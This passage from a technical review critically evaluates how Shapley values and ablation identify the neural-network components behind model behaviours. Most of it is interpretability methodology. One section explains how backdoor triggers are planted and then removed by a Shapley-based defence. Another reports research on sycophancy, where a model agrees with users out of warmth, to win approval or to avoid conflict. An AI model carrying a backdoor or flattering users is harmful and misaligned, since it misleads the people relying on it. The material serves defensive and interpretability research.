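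Most filters had Shapley values near 0, and a few had a large effect. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy.

Because of truncation, nearly all the contributions behind these values were measured in coalitions with at least nine tenths of the filters on, since removing about a tenth at random was enough to break Inception-v3. The concern about running networks with most of their parts off is therefore weaker for this model.

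Ghorbani and Zou also trained a version of the smaller SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches filters off at random during training. Each filter had an even chance of being off, so the network was trained on the same distribution of coalitions that the Banzhaf value averages over. The network still worked after almost half its filters were removed, starting with those with the lowest values. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values still destroyed its performance.

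For each image class, the behaviour score was the fraction of its images that the model recognised. Ghorbani and Zou first set aside the 20% of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy, then looked for filters that mattered for recognising carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells. Removing 40 of these filters sharply reduced recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. One of the important filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because such people appear in many photographs of dumbbells.

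This experiment compared Shapley values with single ablation, which ranks filters by how much the score drops when each is removed alone. Single ablation was less effective at finding the filters a class depends on, as was ranking filters by the size of their weights or responses. However, each class had only 25 test images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by four percentage points.

### Biased and vulnerable filters

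Two further experiments by Ghorbani and Zou concern unwanted behaviour. In the first, SqueezeNet had learned to classify faces as male or female from photographs of celebrities. It was 98% accurate on these photographs but much less accurate on Black women in a second dataset, which Ghorbani and Zou describe as containing equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They used accuracy on this second dataset as the score and removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

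The score that Ghorbani and Zou call a measure of fairness is the average accuracy over the four groups, so it doesn't measure the gap between them. By linearity, a filter's Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values for each group's accuracy. A filter that makes the model somewhat worse for everybody can therefore rank alongside one that harms only Black women. The figures also suggest that the repair made the model less accurate on men. If the groups are equally large, an average gain of 6.8 points is 27.2 points summed over the four groups. Black women gained exactly that much, so the changes for the other three groups must sum to zero. Ghorbani and Zou report a substantial gain for white women, so the two groups of men must together have lost about as much. An auditor who cares about the gap should use it as the score and report each group's accuracy before and after the repair.

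In the second experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that attackers exploit. An adversarial attack alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. The score was the attack's success rate minus the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Again by linearity, a filter ranks high if it helps the attack more than it helps ordinary recognition. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy. After they removed the top 16 filters, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%.

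They warn that this is not an effective defence against an attacker who can inspect the repaired model and design a new attack around the missing filters. The success rate of attacks designed on other models fell by 37% on average. The 0.1% therefore shows how much one particular attack relied on these filters, but not that the vulnerability was located in them.

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons inside a network. With conductance, they had to remove about twice as many filters to reduce Inception-v3's accuracy to chance.

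| Experiment | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| faces: average accuracy after repair | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| attack: filters removed for the same reduction in success | 16 | 20 |
| attack: accuracy left on unaltered images | 67% | 53.2% |
| carousels recognised after removing the top 10 | 20% | 64% |
| carousels recognised after removing the top 20 | 8% | 40% |

The two methods took similar time, 21 and 19 hours on a cluster of 100 machines. This is good evidence that the Shapley ranking is better for choosing which filters to remove from these classifiers.

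### Backdoors

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour planted on purpose. The attacker adds a small trigger, such as a coloured square, to some training images. The trained model then assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, but behaves normally on other images. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to look for the neurons responsible. They scored the network by its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered images it assigns to the attacker's class.

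A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so for each class, Guan and colleagues search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to that class. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class needs an unusually small patch. This patch reveals the backdoor and serves as a substitute trigger in the experiments. The researchers then rank the neurons, remove about 1% of them, and fine-tune the network on the few clean images available.

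With one clean image per class, the method lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, from 99.57% to 0.06%. Accuracy fell from 86.05% to 85.63%. With Fine Pruning, an older defence that removes neurons according to their activity on clean images, the attack success rate was 10.19% and accuracy was 35.39%. The new method also worked on two attacks whose trigger differs from image to image, which suggests that these backdoors also depend on few neurons.

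These results show that the whole procedure works, but they don't isolate the contribution of the Shapley values. Fine-tuning changes the surviving neurons. Fine Pruning also ranks neurons without using the trigger, so some of the advantage over it may come from measuring attack success rather than from using Shapley values. A comparison with a ranking that ablates one neuron at a time and uses the same score would have separated these two explanations.

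Guan and colleagues also depart from the Shapley formula to save time. They ignore contributions measured after the attack success rate falls below about 20%. In the later orders, they tend to remove the neurons that look most suspicious first, so the orders no longer have equal weight. Two identical neurons could then receive different estimates if only one had entered the suspicious group. In their check, 46 of the top 50 neurons after 50 orders with these shortcuts were among the top 70 in a plain run of 5,000 orders. This agreement is enough for choosing which neurons to prune, but it doesn't make the individual estimates accurate Shapley values.

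### Attention heads that get in the way

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, studied a fault that arises in ordinary training. Models trained on many languages often do worse in each of them as the number of languages grows. Held and Yang suspected that some attention heads help with one language and add noise to the others. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples only. They then computed a separate set of Shapley values for each language by setting heads to zero and measuring accuracy, and removed every head whose confidence interval lay entirely below zero.

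On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, this raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. One head had a strongly negative value in 14 of the languages and a positive value in Swahili. Averaging the values over languages would have hidden that difference. The equivalent in a safety analysis would be a component that produces harm on one kind of prompt and prevents it on another.

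The largest gain came on a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Accuracy in Chinese rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after Held and Yang removed 18 heads. Removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3%, although they say that random pruning either has no effect or does harm. About two fifths of the gain therefore doesn't depend on which heads are removed.

The main ranking compared with Shapley values uses the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to a head but not whether the head helps or hurts. Pruning heads by this ranking mostly left accuracy unchanged. This comparison favours a signed measure over an unsigned one. Removing one head at a time also gives a signed score, so it would have been a closer comparison. Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient method.

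Held and Yang stopped each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, to give more weight to the network when it is close to its normal state. The credits in one order then add up to the drop from the intact model to one with half its heads, so the shares no longer divide the whole effect. Interchangeable heads still have equal expected shares, and null players still get 0. When Held and Yang removed heads one after another, accuracy was 1.6 points higher with this version than with ordinary sampled Shapley values, averaged over all numbers of heads removed. Part of that gain may come from less noisy estimates, since they also sampled adaptively, but it may also mean that contributions to large coalitions better predict the effect of pruning.

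### Experts in Mixtral

In June 2025, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applied multi-perturbation analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. In each layer, a router selects two experts for each token. The study treated all 256 experts as players in one game and ablated an expert by removing its output. The scores measured how well the model did arithmetic with large numbers, identified languages and named capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orderings of the experts took almost nine days on one processor.

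One expert in the second layer dominated on all three kinds of task. Removing it lowered average performance by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. The experts in the first six layers tended to matter for the same tasks. In later layers, mostly different experts mattered for arithmetic and for languages.

The researchers then tested the arithmetic values on school maths word problems, a harder task that they had not used to compute the values. Mixtral solves about 65% of these problems.

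| Experts removed | Effect on the maths problems |
|---|---|
| the lowest-valued one | slightly higher accuracy |
| the five lowest | 4% lower |
| the 70 lowest | 14% lower |
| one of the highest | about as much lower as for the 70 lowest |
| the 40 highest | no problems solved |

The values therefore carry over from plain sums to word problems. The paper suggests that the lowest-valued expert does harm because the router sometimes picks it for tokens it isn't suited to. But an expert that the router rarely picks can't have much effect either way, so some of the ranking may just reflect how often the router uses each expert. The study compares high-valued experts with low-valued ones. Ranking the experts by usage would take almost no computation and would show how much the nine days of computation added.

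*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* also introduces a summary of the shares that stays the same however the analyst numbers the components. If neuron i has share cᵢ, let pᵢ = cᵢ²/Σcⱼ². The index of distributed computation for n neurons is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.

The index is 1 when all neurons have equal shares and 0 when one neuron has everything. It uses squared values, which removes the sign, so a neuron that suppresses a behaviour counts as much as one that produces it. In small handwritten-digit classifiers, the index was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for 1, and it fell when training penalised large weights.

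Because Shapley values are linear, the same study could treat every pixel of 32 generated faces as a separate score, which gave each of the generator's 1,987 filters its own map of contributions. The researchers grouped filters with similar maps and switched off whole groups. Removing the group for brown hair made the person blond, and removing the group for teeth turned an open smile into a closed one. The maps correctly showed where the removed filters contributed, but they couldn't show what plausible alternative the remaining filters would produce.

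### Shapley values as one step in a larger method

*Circuit Fingerprints*, from February 2026, computes exact Shapley values for a game with only three players, the query, key and value of one attention head. Each player carries its signal from the original prompt when it is on and from a contrasting prompt when it is off, which gives eight coalitions per head. The score is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from a wrong one. The experiment doesn't run the rest of the model, so it doesn't test whether the model's answer changes.

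In GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming an indirect object, queries got the largest shares in the name movers, while keys got the largest shares in the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Because the formula splits every joint effect of query and key equally, the difference between their shares depends only on the other dividends:

φ_Q − φ_K = d(Q) − d(K) + ½[d(Q, V) − d(K, V)].

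If a head's query and key have no effect without each other, they receive equal shares. The difference between the two kinds of head therefore reflects a measured asymmetry, although the size of each share still depends on the Shapley value's equal split of joint effects.

The method then uses these shares as weights when it scores connections between components. The circuits it finds come fairly close to those of gradient methods. On the GPT-2 Small task, the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's was 0.06, against 0.03 for the gradient methods. Because this comparison tests the whole procedure, showing whether the Shapley weights help would require testing a version that weights query, key and value equally.

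*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (May 2026) uses Shapley values to choose which parts of a network to freeze, because a network that learns tasks in sequence tends to overwrite what it learned first. After each task, the method computes values for the filters of an image classifier, using mean ablation and accuracy, and freezes the filters with the highest values. On ten successive tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it reached 79.76% accuracy when each image came with its task number. Winning SubNetwork, which also freezes part of the network, reached 64.00%.

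The paper attributes this gap to the Shapley ranking. But Winning SubNetwork learns which weights to use during training, so the two methods differ in more than how they rank filters. The results on the largest dataset are also inconsistent. For ten tasks without task numbers, the method scores 41.30% in one table and 39.42% in another, while the runner-up scores 38.42%, so the lead is either 2.88 points or 1 point.

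### Shapley values of a separate predictor

Some papers report a Shapley value for every attention head, but the players in their game are measurements of the heads rather than the heads themselves. They record a measurement from each head, train a second model to predict from these measurements whether the language model's answer is correct, and use SHAP to divide the second model's prediction among the measurements. Removing a player therefore hides a measurement from the second model and doesn't change how the language model runs.

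Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention, because wide spread tends to accompany wrong answers. One of their predictors is a logistic regression, which multiplies each head's reading hₖ by a coefficient βₖ and adds up the results. If the score is this sum and a hidden reading takes its average value h̄ₖ, revealing reading k always changes the score by the same amount, whatever else the predictor knows. Its Shapley value is therefore

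βₖ(hₖ − h̄ₖ).

This expression does not depend on what the language model would do without the head. A head whose attention spreads out because an earlier component failed could predict errors very well without causing any of them. Redundant heads are also a problem, because Ostmeier and colleagues train the regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to 0. If two heads always give the same reading, the predictor can use one and ignore the other. The finding that heads in the middle layers have the largest SHAP values is useful for building an error detector, but it is at most a hint about where the errors arise.

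In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested how well SHAP values predict the effects of ablation. They sorted the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, into clusters and trained a predictor to tell from the clusters whether the next token would be correct. The predictor was 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task. They then set heads to zero, starting with those whose SHAP values pointed most strongly either to a correct token or to a wrong one.

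Removing a few heads from either end of the SHAP ranking improved the results, and removing many from either end made the model fail completely. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the values did pick out heads with unusual influence. But their sign did not show whether a head helps or harms the model, which an analyst has to find out by ablating the head. The largest improvement was on predicting the ends of lines, where the 15-billion-parameter model gained 271 correct tokens out of 2,000. Half of those 2,000 were cases that the model had originally got wrong, so the gain in ordinary use could be quite different.

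### What the removal tests establish

Most of the studies that ablated components checked the Shapley values by removing the components ranked highest or lowest. The studies differ in which other rankings they tested the same way.

| Study | Components | Behaviour score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou | filters | accuracy, recognition of one class, attack success minus accuracy | random choice, weight size, response size, single ablation, conductance |
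| Guan and colleagues | neurons | success of a backdoor | other complete defences |
| Held and Yang | attention heads | accuracy in one language | random choice, gradient size |
| *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* | experts | performance on nine tasks | high-valued against low-valued experts |

These tests give causal evidence about the removed sets of components. When removing ten filters halves a classifier's accuracy and removing twenty random ones leaves it unchanged, those ten clearly contribute to its accuracy. The comparison with single ablation in image classifiers is also some evidence that averaging over coalitions finds important filters that single ablation misses.

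Removal tests are much weaker evidence about the shares, because they use only the ranking. In the three-component example, Shapley values, Banzhaf values and single ablation all rank C first, and removing C ends the harm, so all three methods pass. Removing components from the bottom of the ranking would be more informative here, because A and B have the lowest Shapley values, yet removing both also ends the harm. The harm can therefore depend on a group of components even when each has a low value.

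One could test the shares by using them to predict the scores of other coalitions, starting from v(∅) and adding the share of each component that is on. For C alone this predicts 2/3, but the true score is 0. The shares are correct Shapley values, but they mispredict this score because the components interact. Any other fixed shares that add up to the total would also mispredict some coalition in this game. Removal experiments therefore can't confirm that 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 is the correct division, and only the axioms justify it.

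None of these studies tests the symmetry axiom. They state it as a property of the formula, sometimes imprecisely. For example, Fakhar and Hilgetag write that relabelling two functionally interchangeable elements doesn't change their contributions, which conflates equal treatment with anonymity. The finding that Shapley values outperform single ablation isn't evidence for symmetry either, because single ablation also satisfies equal treatment. Removing either of two interchangeable components from the intact model leaves the same score.

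Exact Shapley values always satisfy the symmetry axiom, but estimates can violate it. An analyst can easily check for this by replacing one neuron with two copies that keep its incoming weights and have each outgoing weight halved. The network still computes the same function, and the copies are interchangeable, so any difference between their estimated shares is an estimation error. The check would be especially useful for procedures that favour some orders of components over others, such as the one in the backdoor study.

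To find out whether equal weights are the best choice for a given purpose, researchers would have to compute ordinary Shapley values and unequally weighted ones (for example, with weights that depend on the layer) from the same coalition scores. They would then have to compare how well each ranking of components predicts the effect of removing components on new prompts.

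## From a share of the effect to the cause of a harmful behaviour

An analyst who asks which components cause a harmful behaviour may want to know any of four things: how much of the behaviour each component accounts for, which components are enough to produce it, which ones an engineer would have to change to stop it, and which are responsible for it on a given prompt. Shapley values answer only the question of how much. In the three-component example, where the harm needs C together with A or B, the answers are:

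| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does each component account for? | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |
| Which components are enough? | A with C, or B with C |
| Which must change to stop the harm? | C alone, or A together with B |
| Which are responsible? | C to degree 1, A and B to degree 1/2 |

### Sufficient and blocking sets

A set of components is sufficient if the model shows the behaviour with only that set on. It is blocking if ablating the set from the intact model stops the behaviour. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and likewise for blocking sets. When the score is a rate, the analyst has to decide what counts as stopping the behaviour, for example a rate below 1%.

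Suppose that switching on more components never stops the behaviour. Ablating a set T then stops it exactly when the components left on contain no sufficient set, which means that T has a member in every sufficient set. C is in both {A, C} and {B, C}, so {C} is blocking, and so is {A, B}, which has a member in each. {A} isn't blocking, because ablating A leaves {B, C} on. By the same argument, a set is sufficient exactly when it has a member in every blocking set.

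In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a version of this for circuits and use it to look for the smallest circuit. In small image classifiers, they collect blocking sets of up to three neurons or filters. They then compute the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set they collected, which gives a minimum size for any working circuit.

A safety analyst usually needs to go from sufficient sets to blocking sets, and a single circuit isn't enough for that. Someone who had found only {A, C} would expect ablating A to stop the harm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that the circuit a study finds is generally not the only one that works, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a move from single minimal circuits to families of them. If the analyst overlooks one circuit in the family, the harm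 can continue after the ablation. An analyst can also search for blocking sets directly, but for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, testing all single heads and pairs takes 10,440 ablations, and testing all sets of three takes another 487,344.

In models trained to refuse, a blocking set may not overlap every sufficient set, because switching on a refusal component may stop the harm. Suppose component H writes a harmful answer, R suppresses it and D disables R. With all three on, the answer is harmful. H alone is sufficient for the harm, yet ablating only D stops it. Ablating R as well brings the harm back. The Shapley values are 5/6 for H, 1/3 for D and −1/6 for R, and the negative value at least indicates that R suppresses the harm.

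Hadad and colleagues give another case in which single ablations mislead. In their toy network, which should output x₂, one component passes on x₂ and two others each pass on x₁. The network combines the three outputs by XOR, so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Ablating any one component makes the network's output wrong on some inputs, so all three look necessary, but ablating both copies of x₁ together leaves it correct.

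### The same shares with different remedies

The shares don't determine which sets are blocking. In a modified version of the toy model, the harm occurs when C is on, or when A and B are both on.

| The harm occurs when | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets | Shapley values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is on with A or B | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| C is on, or A and B both are | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

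Ablating C stops the harm in the original model but not in the changed one, although the components have the same shares in both. The shares match because a coalition's score in the changed model is 1 minus the original score of all the components outside it. A component therefore adds the same amount in a given order in one model as it does in the reverse order in the other, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. Every game has a mirror image of this kind, with the same Shapley values.

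*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) reaches the same numbers in an example with three guards. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Preventing the death requires guard 3 and one of the others. The paper uses Shapley values to measure responsibility, giving guard 3 a value of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Like C in the changed model, guard 3 can cause the death alone but cannot prevent it alone.

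### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures a cause's responsibility by the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If that number is k, the cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1). Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, the outcome depends on every vote for the winner, so each has degree 1. When the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has degree 1/6. Shapley values, unlike these degrees, divide a total among the players. If the players are the votes for the winner, each has a Shapley value of 1/6 in the 6–5 election and 1/11 in the 11–0 election.

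Suppose that ablations are the only changes allowed and that switching on more components never stops the behaviour. A component's degree is then 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains it, because ablating the other members of that set makes the component decisive. In the original toy model, C forms a blocking set alone and has degree 1, while A and B form a minimal blocking set together and each have degree 1/2. In the changed model, every minimal blocking set has two members, so all three components have degree 1/2. The degrees differ between the two models, although the Shapley values are the same.

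The degree of responsibility also distinguishes two sufficient causes from two necessary ones. Each component's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, but its degree is 1/2 when either component is enough to produce the behaviour and 1 when the behaviour needs both. An engineer can use the degree more directly than the Shapley value, since a degree of 1 means that ablating the component alone stops the behaviour.

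The degree also has a weakness. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that it ignores how many minimal sets of changes there are. In the changed model, C belongs to both minimal blocking sets and A to only one. The Shapley values reflect this difference, but the degrees don't. Database researchers have a similar choice of measures when they ask how much a stored fact contributes to a query's answer. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) shows that one rival measure is the Banzhaf value under another name, and acknowledges that nobody has yet established why one measure should be preferred. For components, the list of minimal blocking sets is more useful than either the Shapley value or the degree, when an analyst can get it.

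### When one cause pre-empts another

Chockler and Halpern test their definition on a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model that records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A finer model also records whose rock hit. With Billy's miss held fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2 if we exclude the case where she doesn't throw and Billy still misses, on the grounds that Billy never misses.

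A backup head can get credit for harmful behaviour that another head produced. Suppose head A writes the user's opinion into the residual stream, and head B writes it only if A hasn't. Either head is enough to produce the behaviour, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The coalition scores don't show which head wrote the opinion in the intact model. An analyst can find out by freezing B at its inactive output and then ablating A. If the behaviour stops, A produced it on this prompt.

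Baier and colleagues object to holding Suzy alone responsible. They argue that nobody in the story can choose to make Billy's rock miss, and that if two assassins shot the same person, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. The first argument has less force for heads, because an analyst can freeze any head's output. But the case of the assassins resembles the engineer's problem, since B will produce the harm once A is gone. The engineer should therefore name A as the cause when investigating one harmful answer, but has to deal with both heads when repairing the network.

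Causing a harmful behaviour does not make a component blameworthy. Baier and colleagues require three things before they hold a person responsible: the ability to act intentionally, a causal link to the outcome, and the possibility of acting otherwise. An attention head has only the causal link. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the responsibility an agent should expect to bear given what it knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Blame in this sense applies to the people who build and deploy a model.

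### Three modes of sycophancy

A behaviour with one name may cover several effects rather than a single one to divide among components. Jain and colleagues distinguish three modes of sycophancy, in which a model agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations with pressure to agree, each under four sets of persona instructions, one for each mode and one neutral. A language-model judge that saw only the answers picked the right persona 57.8% of the time from five options, which were these four and one that resisted flattery. Simple classifiers applied to the residual stream separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The wording of the instructions doesn't fully explain this separation, because classifiers distinguished the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 in a smaller test without personas.

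Jain and colleagues then ablated 96 heads in six layers, one at a time. Twenty-six of them disturbed the model's predictions over 1.5 times as much in the warmth mode as in the other two on average. No head was selective in this way for approval or conflict avoidance. The study concludes that the modes largely share the same heads, and describes heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 and head 5 in layer 18 as backups that can replace one another. Its joint ablations in the warmth mode don't support that description:

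| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 in layer 22 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 10 and 11 in layer 22 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| 9 in layer 22 and 5 in layer 18 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| the six priority heads | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| the top ten heads | 0.072 | 0.070 |

Jain and colleagues call heads redundant when their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. But when heads can substitute for each other, ablating both has more effect than that sum. Ablating heads 10 and 11 together has less effect than ablating head 11 alone, which scores 0.011, so ablating head 10 seems to undo some of the damage. They also say that the six priority heads compensate for each other when all six are ablated, but an ablated head can't compensate for anything.

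A simpler explanation is that the heads' effects on the logits may just add up, and that they appear to interact only because the effects are measured by KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads change the logits by x and y separately and by x + y together, their joint effect is proportional to |x + y|², while the sum of their separate effects is proportional to |x|² + |y|². The ratio of the joint effect to the sum can then be anything from 0, if the changes cancel, to 2, if they are equal. The six pairs in the study have ratios between 0.16 and 1.74, which are all within this range.

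The study also looked for directions in the residual stream that carry each mode. Adding eight of them at layer 18 during a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86% of the shift towards warmth and 40% of the shift towards conflict avoidance. The standard deviation was 34 percentage points for approval-seeking and about 230 for the others, so only the approval-seeking figure is reliable. Removing 32 directions at layer 22 had an effect of less than 0.07 in every mode, on a scale where 1 is the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output.

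Jain and colleagues infer that the directions can induce sycophancy but are barely needed for it. That may be right, but the scale exaggerates the contrast, because zeroing a whole layer disrupts much more than sycophancy. They also removed the directions only at the last token, so information about the persona could still reach later layers from earlier tokens. The measure was again KL divergence, which doesn't measure whether the answers became less sycophantic.

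They computed no Shapley values, so what these would add must be inferred. An analyst could score all 1,024 coalitions of the top ten heads by how often the model endorses a false claim. Each head would then get a positive or negative share, and the coalition scores would show whether any heads really replace one another. But an overall sycophancy rate averages over the modes, so a head's opposite effects in different modes could cancel in its share. A share for the directions would also average the effects of adding and removing them, as in the either-or game. An analyst should therefore compute the shares for each mode separately and report the results of the adding and removing experiments alongside them.

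### Impossibility theorems

Even correct shares may not predict what a particular change to the model would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for input features in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider someone who wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes slightly, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan.

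The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for a given case minus its average output over reference data, which is a form of efficiency. A method is linear, in the sense used here, if a feature's attribution depends only on its own function when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

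Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around its present value, and some of the reference data lie further away.
- The class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the present value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the present value is compatible with any attribution. If a model uses only the credit score, the score's attribution is the output for this applicant minus the average output over the reference data. Changing the model's outputs for distant scores can change that average without affecting its behaviour near the applicant's score. Suppose the applicant's output is 0.6, and half of the reference data lie nearby, also with an average output of 0.6. The attribution is 0 if the distant half averages 0.6 as well, but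 0.2 if the distant half averages 0.2, because the overall average is then 0.4. In both cases, the output could be rising, falling or flat around the applicant's score.

Two models can therefore have the same attributions and respond in opposite ways. A test that uses only the attributions can't distinguish them. If it outputs "rising" with probability h, it is correct with probability h for the rising model and 1 − h for the falling one, so its average accuracy is 1/2, no better than guessing.

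This result describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found much the same in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict which way the output would move, or if it would move much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

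The theorems don't apply directly to components that are either on or off, because these have no settings close to the current one. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. The argument is still relevant if an engineer wants to reduce an attention head's output by a tenth, because on-off experiments don't measure the settings in between.

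Switches have a similar limitation, though. When a component's share is 1/2, ablating it alone has no effect in the either-or game and the full effect in the both-needed game. Averages of the two games give the same share with every effect in between.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output can't change faster than the features. For a component, the direct approach is to ablate it.

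*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, and checks by computer, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. The closest parallel for components is that a retrained model may divide the same work among its heads differently.

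### Direct contributions

One way of dividing an effect needs neither orders nor ablation. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the final stream r is a sum, and so is its projection onto any fixed direction d:

⟨r, d⟩ = ⟨r₀, d⟩ + Σ ⟨oᵢ, d⟩, summed over all components i,

where r₀ is the starting vector, oᵢ is the output of component i and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Each term in the sum is a component's direct contribution. An analyst gets all of them from a single run. (A transformer rescales the stream before computing the logits, so for logits the sum is exact only if the analyst holds that scale fixed.)

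The drawback is that a component gets no credit for its effects through other components. In the three-component example, only C writes the harmful answer, so C's direct contribution is 1, while A and B each have a direct contribution of 0.

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) shows the same problem in how six language models refuse harmful requests. The study compares pairs of prompts that differ in a single harmful word. The average difference in the residual stream between the two responses defines a refusal direction, and heads with large contributions along it are called refusal heads. Detection heads, mainly in early and middle layers, shift their attention to the harmful word. When Chu and colleagues zeroed the detection heads, the later refusal heads contributed less. Zeroing certain MLP neurons between the two groups of heads reduced the contribution even more.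 The sum of direct contributions assigns all of the refusal heads' output to those heads, so it misses the detection heads' indirect effect through them.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (ICML 2026) uses both direct contributions and interventions to study refusal in four open models. Attention layers supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content. MLP layers contributed more diffusely, and some worked against refusal. Steering through only 28–48% of the upstream components preserved 88–101% of the full steering effect, while steering through the remaining components alone largely failed to produce refusals.

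These tests show that the selected set is sufficient for steering and the rest isn't, but not that it is the only set for which this is true. In the three-component example, {A, C} would pass both tests because it produces the harm and B alone doesn't, but {B, C} would pass them too.

Direct contributions are still worth calculating before Shapley values, because they take little compute and their signs show which components counteract the behaviour. The two are also worth comparing, because a component with a large Shapley value and a small direct contribution probably acts through other components, or compensates for them when they are switched off.

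### What a report of Shapley values has to state

A reader can't use Shapley values without knowing the following:

1. The components: how the analyst divided the network, which parts stayed on throughout, and whether the analyst settled this before seeing any shares.
2. The ablation: what replaced each output, which reference prompts supplied the replacements, and the score with every component ablated.
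3. The behaviour score: its formula, the prompts, and a second measure of whether the ablated model still works. If the behaviour may have several modes, each needs its own shares.
4. The sampling error: the number of orders and prompts, a confidence interval for each share, and any shortcut that gave some orders more weight. When two intervals overlap heavily, the report shouldn't rank those components.
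5. The interactions: which pairs replace or reinforce each other, which minimal sufficient and blocking sets the analyst found, and up to what size the search was complete. "No blocking pair among these 12 heads" is a useful finding, but "no blocking pair found" isn't.
6. A joint-ablation check: what happens on new inputs when the analyst ablates whole sets of components.

The analyst should choose the sets for the joint-ablation check before running it. These should include the proposed blocking sets and at least one group of components with low shares, since such a group can also be blocking, as A and B are. A random set of the same size and type should serve as a control. Printing the measured scores next to those the shares predict lets the reader see how badly the shares mislead when treated as the effects of removal.

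The inputs have to be new because the results can depend heavily on the examples used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with others that represent the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. In Hadad and colleagues' image classifiers, circuits that matched the model on sampled images stayed faithful throughout a small region around those images in only 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits mathematically proven to stay faithful throughout that region were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. Such proofs aren't yet practical for large language models, so analysts of those models have to rely on samples.

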